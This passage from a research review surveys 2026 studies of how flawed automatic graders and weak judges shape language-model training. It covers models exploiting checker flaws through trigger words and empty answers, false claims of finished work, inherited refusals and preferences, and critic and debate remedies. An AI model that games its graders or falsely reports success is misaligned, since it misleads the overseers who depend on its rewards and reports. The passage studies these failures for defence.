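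False claims take over because the supervisor accepts them at a higher rate than real successes. If it accepted only 50% of false claims, they would peak at about 3% of attempts and then die out. A behaviour that the agent never tries can't spread, however readily the supervisor would accept it.

### Mistakes that a model can repeat

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards from answer keys, software tests or language-model judges. It concludes that the damage depends less on how often the checker is wrong than on whether the trained model can find a mistake and exploit it repeatedly. Random mistakes mostly slow learning, as in the experiments by Rad's and Plesner's teams. Mistakes that the model can trigger repeatedly tend to cause either a collapse or a plateau, in which the reward keeps rising but true performance doesn't.

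The clearest example is a controlled experiment in which Egashira and colleagues planted flaws in a program that checked arithmetic answers. A model trained with a sound checker got 85.6% of problems right. When the checker accepted wrong answers containing the word "python", the model got 0.6% right. When the word was "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. A word that worked only half the time did no such harm, because using it brought too little reward compared with solving the problem.

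Language-model judges have flaws like these even when no one plants them. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, 94% of the trained model's responses became the words "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted as an answer. In another, five of ten training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty responses.

Random mistakes did much less harm to Qwen2.5-7B in an experiment by Lv and colleagues. The model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark when they reversed the reward on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed the reward on 30%, so a model can fail even when the mistakes have no pattern to exploit.

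In the survey, judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made the trained model worse than before training, while judges with at least 92% improved it. On a balanced test, 81% accuracy corresponds to an index of 0.62, and at that level random mistakes would only have slowed learning, so the judges' real mistakes were apparently more harmful than random ones.

The general pattern is plausible, but the evidence comes from a narrow range of experiments. Of the 46 studies that train a model, 44 use a Qwen model, and most of the tasks are mathematical. Several of the main results come from a single run or a single pairing of model and judge. Some Qwen models may also have seen the benchmark problems before. Random rewards raised one Qwen model's score on a mathematics benchmark by 21 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29. Gupta and Joshi found no studies that trained agents on judgements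 of long tasks, so the evidence for this kind of supervision is indirect.

The pattern is also partly true by definition, because Gupta and Joshi call a wrongful acceptance exploitable if the model can produce it often enough for training to reinforce it. Knowing in advance which mistakes are exploitable would be more useful. In the arithmetic experiment, the damage depended on how often the model used the password before training and how much reward it gained by doing so. A developer could estimate both only for a flaw they already knew about.

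### Wrong answers stay with their questions

In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) tested whether a model learns a supervisor's mistakes only for the questions it trained on or carries them over to new ones. In 814 training runs, they trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to answer short factual questions from memory or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" 0.5, so a guess was worthwhile only if it was more likely right than wrong. Each run trained a model on 750 questions and tested it on about 750 others.

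The judges were five open models with about 8 to 13 billion parameters. They saw the question and the answer, but no answer key, and gave a probability that the answer was correct. For comparison, Yue and Vance also trained models with an answer key, with the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, and with a judge that could read the correct answer. Most of the five open judges were slightly larger than the models they judged, so the experiment tests supervisors of similar strength rather than clearly weaker ones.

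After training, a judge accepted its own student's wrong answers to the training questions 34 percentage points more often than the other judges did. This was because the student had learned to give wrong answers that its particular judge would accept, not because the judge recognised its student.

On new questions, the difference was only 3 points. The student had memorised one accepted mistake per question, and knowing that a judge accepts the wrong author for one book doesn't help with another. Yue and Vance confirmed this with an artificial grader that accepted 35% of wrong answers, chosen by a formula with no pattern that a model could learn. After its students were trained, the grader accepted 83% to 85% of their wrong answers to the training questions, but only 35% to 36% of their wrong answers to new ones.

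Training with a lenient judge still led to more wrong answers on new questions. Llama gave 18 per 100 after training with the Qwen judge at its ordinary setting, compared with 11 after training on the answer key. The judge had accepted so many answers that saying "I don't know" rarely earned a better score, so Llama never learned to say it.

Training mostly taught the models to use their own uncertainty. They picked up little more of a grader's knowledge than of its mistakes. Yue and Vance compared the trained models with an untrained model that answered each question 32 times and abstained on the questions where its answers varied most. On a 100-point scale, models trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below this method. Those trained with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the grader scored 0.3 points above it, which could be chance. The graders' knowledge corrected about one answer per 100 new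 questions.

This suggests that a supervisor doesn't need to know the answers to teach a model when to abstain. Yue and Vance got similar results without a judge. They rewarded the model for giving an answer that at least 20 of its 32 attempts before training had agreed on, and for saying "I don't know" when there was no such answer. Across six combinations of model and dataset, this scored an average of 0.2 points below training with the answer key. It did 3.4 points worse for Qwen on one set of trivia questions, because Qwen often repeated the same wrong answer.

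### Doubts spread to a whole category

To make lenient judges stricter, Yue and Vance raised the probability a judge had to give an answer before accepting it, until each judge accepted only 35% of the untrained model's answers. This put the Qwen judge's threshold at about 98%, so it rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it gave that answer only 96%.

The training questions included twelve capitals of former states that Llama had answered correctly, and the strict Qwen judge rejected eleven of them. Before training, Llama also knew the capitals of 187 former states that weren't in the training questions. After training, it said "I don't know" for 98% of them, including the Ottoman Empire and Yugoslavia, but it still answered for Kazakhstan and the United States. When the researchers prevented it from writing "I don't know", it got 94% of the refused capitals right,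 so it hadn't forgotten them.

To check that those few verdicts were the cause, Yue and Vance copied another judge's verdicts onto the training questions and changed only the ones about the twelve capitals:

| Correct former-state answers rejected, out of 12 | Known capitals Llama then refused | Known capitals Qwen then refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
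| 12 | 97% | 76% |

These are averages of two runs each, and the runs varied. With no rejections, one Llama run refused 9% of the capitals and the other 54%. But the result was even clearer in the same test with a more lenient grader, where Llama refused 5% of the capitals when the grader accepted all twelve answers and 90% when it rejected them all.

The students also turned their judges' tendencies into rules about which questions to answer. One strict judge would have rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day states. The Llama models it trained refused 89% of questions about former states but only 5% of those about present-day ones.

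When Yue and Vance had the Qwen judge answer a set of trivia questions itself, it could give 67% to 81% of the correct answers that it rejected when strict, depending on which student had written them. Its doubts therefore did not come mainly from ignorance, and a supervisor that is good at a task can still pass its grading errors on to a student.

A developer might easily miss the loss. On new questions, students trained on the strict judges' verdicts refused 25.5 of every 100 answers they knew, while students trained with random rejections refused 26.6 at the same overall rate of abstention. Only a breakdown by category would show the difference. Letting five judges vote didn't help, because they doubted the same answers. Students trained on the majority verdict refused 85% (Qwen) and 95% (Llama) of the former-state capitals they knew.

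Answer style carried over too. When a grader rewarded long wrong answers, students gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. A model can detect features such as the length of its answer or the type of question, and it can apply what it has learned when the same feature appears again.

Bad conduct, like style, probably spreads from task to task more easily than wrong facts do. A supervisor that accepts a wrong date trains the model to give that date, but a claim that the work is finished looks much the same after any task. If a supervisor tends to accept such claims, as Sun's team suspected of judges of computer-use agents, the model could learn to make them on any kind of task. Yue and Vance didn't test this. They used short factual questions and small models, and a penalty kept the models close to their starting point. When they removed the penalty, between 22% and 94% of the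 answers to new questions changed.

### Tastes that pass through the scores

A supervisor can even pass on a preference unrelated to the task. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) gave judges a favourite animal, either in their instructions or through fine-tuning. The students wrote lists of numbers or invented words, which could not include the animals' names. Lists that the judge would have been more likely to write earned higher rewards. Each student was a Llama or Qwen model with 1 or 1.7 billion parameters, and its judge was a copy of the same model.

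Training changes a model in many ways unrelated to animals, so Kim and Choi ran their experiments in pairs. Both runs in a pair started from the same model, but their judges had different favourite animals. Kim and Choi then measured how much the two students' preferences between those two animals differed after training.

The researchers tested 48 combinations of model, type of judge, type of list and pair of animals. Two failed a check on the lists before any judge was involved. In 17 others, the students moved towards their judges' favourites by more than chance would explain, under a standard that expects 5% of such findings to be false. One more narrowly missed that standard, and the researchers detected no reliable effect in the remaining 28. A few of the estimates showed movement away from the judges' favourites.

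The effects were small. Kim and Choi measure effect size as half the difference between the paired students' shifts in log-probability, so a value of 0.035 means that one animal's name became about 7% more likely relative to the other's. With fine-tuned Llama judges, invented words, and a comparison of sloths with lemurs, the effect was 0.082, or about 18%. Even so, those students' choices hardly changed when they were asked to choose an animal.

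Judges passed their preference for an animal to the student through features that a reader would probably overlook. They favoured invented words that shared letters with the animal's name, and having a favourite animal also changed the size of the numbers they favoured. The student picks up the preference only if learning to write such strings also makes it more likely to name the animal, which depends on the student as well as the judge. When the judge and student came from different model families, the judge's preference still affected its scores, but Kim and Choi detected no transfer.

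This makes the finding more worrying for a model that judges its own copies than for a weak supervisor from another family. The reward also carried much more information than an ordinary judgement, because a probability can reflect a slight preference for certain letters far more precisely than a decision to accept or reject a list. Kim and Choi also report that judges made to prefer rude, harsh or persuasive answers could pass these dispositions on to the student's answers, which would be more serious than passing on a preference for sloths.

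### Adding a critic

Training amplifies the supervisor's mistakes in accepting wrong answers, so one remedy is to help the supervisor find an answer's faults before it decides. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model solved a problem and argued for its answer. The same model, acting as critic, examined the answer and said whether it agreed. A weaker judge read the exchange and decided whether the answer was correct. For comparison, the judge also evaluated the solver's argument without a critic, a setup called consultancy.

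The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require inferring a rule from examples of coloured grids. Each judge received a score from 0 to 100 for how well it identified both correct and wrong answers.

| Solver and critic | Judge | Problems | Judge solves alone | Gain from the critic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 28.8% | 15.7 |
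| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 65.2% | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 59.0% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | 52.0% | −0.2 |

The differences in the last two rows could be due to chance. The gain for Qwen3.5-35B fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points when the researchers simplified the judge's prompt, because the simpler prompt improved the judge's performance without a critic.

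Gemini 3 Flash is the closest of these judges to a supervisor that can't do the task. It solved only one puzzle in eight, but the published error rates show that it could often tell whether Gemini 3.1 Pro had solved one:

| What Gemini 3 Flash saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 83% | 36% | 0.47 |
| The answer and the solver's argument | 99% | 49% | 0.50 |
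| The answer and both sides' arguments | 100% | 22% | 0.78 |

The solver's argument made the judge more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong. The critic gave the judge reasons to reject the wrong ones. There were only 45 wrong answers, so these percentages are rough.

Most of the judges' mistakes were wrongful acceptances, which Elasky and colleagues call over-endorsements. These made up at least 70% of the errors in 14 of the 20 combinations of model pair and format. With a critic, Gemini 3 Flash made ten mistakes, all of them wrongful acceptances. Judges make fewer mistakes with a critic, but the remaining ones are mostly the kind that training can amplify. They may also be hard to remove with more criticism, because the solver and critic are the same model and will often miss the same errors.

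A critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. Neither condition held in the two pairs without a gain. The smaller gpt-oss model did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. In one programming problem, the critic pointed out that the solution failed when the input was zero. The judge responded with a table that wrongly showed the program having a special rule for zero, and accepted the solution.

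A single statement from the critic worked about as well as several rounds of debate. When Qwen3.5-122B replaced the 35-billion-parameter model as judge, the critic's advantage over one-sided advice shrank from 14.0 to 3.3 points, mainly because the stronger judge needed less help.

### Letting the advisers settle it

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two strong models cooperate instead of arguing for fixed positions. The models began with different answers to a difficult multiple-choice question, then looked for the exact point on which they disagreed and examined the evidence. They could change their answers along the way. A judge then read the discussion and chose an answer.

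On 620 questions where exactly one of the two models was initially right, the judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, averaged 62.1% accuracy after a cooperative discussion and 49.2% after a debate. Picking between the two answers at random would have scored 50%, so the debate did not help the judges choose.

The cooperative discussion worked mostly because the two models settled on an answer before the judge decided. They agreed at least 96% of the time, and the judge accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases, so its own ability hardly mattered. On these questions, the more accurate model in each pair had started with the right answer 64.6% of the time on average. A judge that always trusted that model would have done slightly better than one that read the discussion, but it would have had to know which model to trust.

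This also explains why stronger judges gained less from cooperation. Jiang and colleagues compared judges of different strengths, using GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as advisers. The weakest judges were 6.3 percentage points more accurate after a cooperative discussion than after a debate, while the two stronger groups were 3.7 and 2.8 points less accurate. Debate helped the stronger judges, and they lost that help when the advisers agreed on a wrong answer. These figures compare cooperation with debate, so they don't show that cooperation was worse for strong judges than having no advice.

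Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers are trying to find the truth. That may be reasonable for a one-off question, but if one adviser is the model in training, it earns a reward whenever the discussion ends with its answer. It could learn to persuade the other adviser, and the judge would almost always accept the answer they agreed on.

### Remedies during training

Neither team trained a model on the improved labels. Elasky and colleagues measured the labels on answers from models that had never been rewarded for persuading the judge, and Jiang and colleagues tested discussions under similar conditions. A model trained on these labels might find arguments that both the critic and the judge accept, and the judge could again accept wrong answers more often.

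Gupta and Joshi count only seven studies that tested a defence against exploitable acceptances while a model was training. In one of them, Li and colleagues searched for short strings that fooled a judge and fine-tuned the judge to reject them. This prevented all eight of the collapses that wrongful acceptances had caused on two datasets. But when they searched again, they found new strings that the fine-tuned judges accepted between 9% and 31% of the time.

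Egashira and colleagues replaced the flawed checker with a perfect one at regular intervals. Where the flaw had caused a plateau, using the perfect checker on every tenth training step was enough to turn the plateau into a delay. Where the flaw had caused a collapse, they needed the perfect checker on every second step, and the model still used the password.
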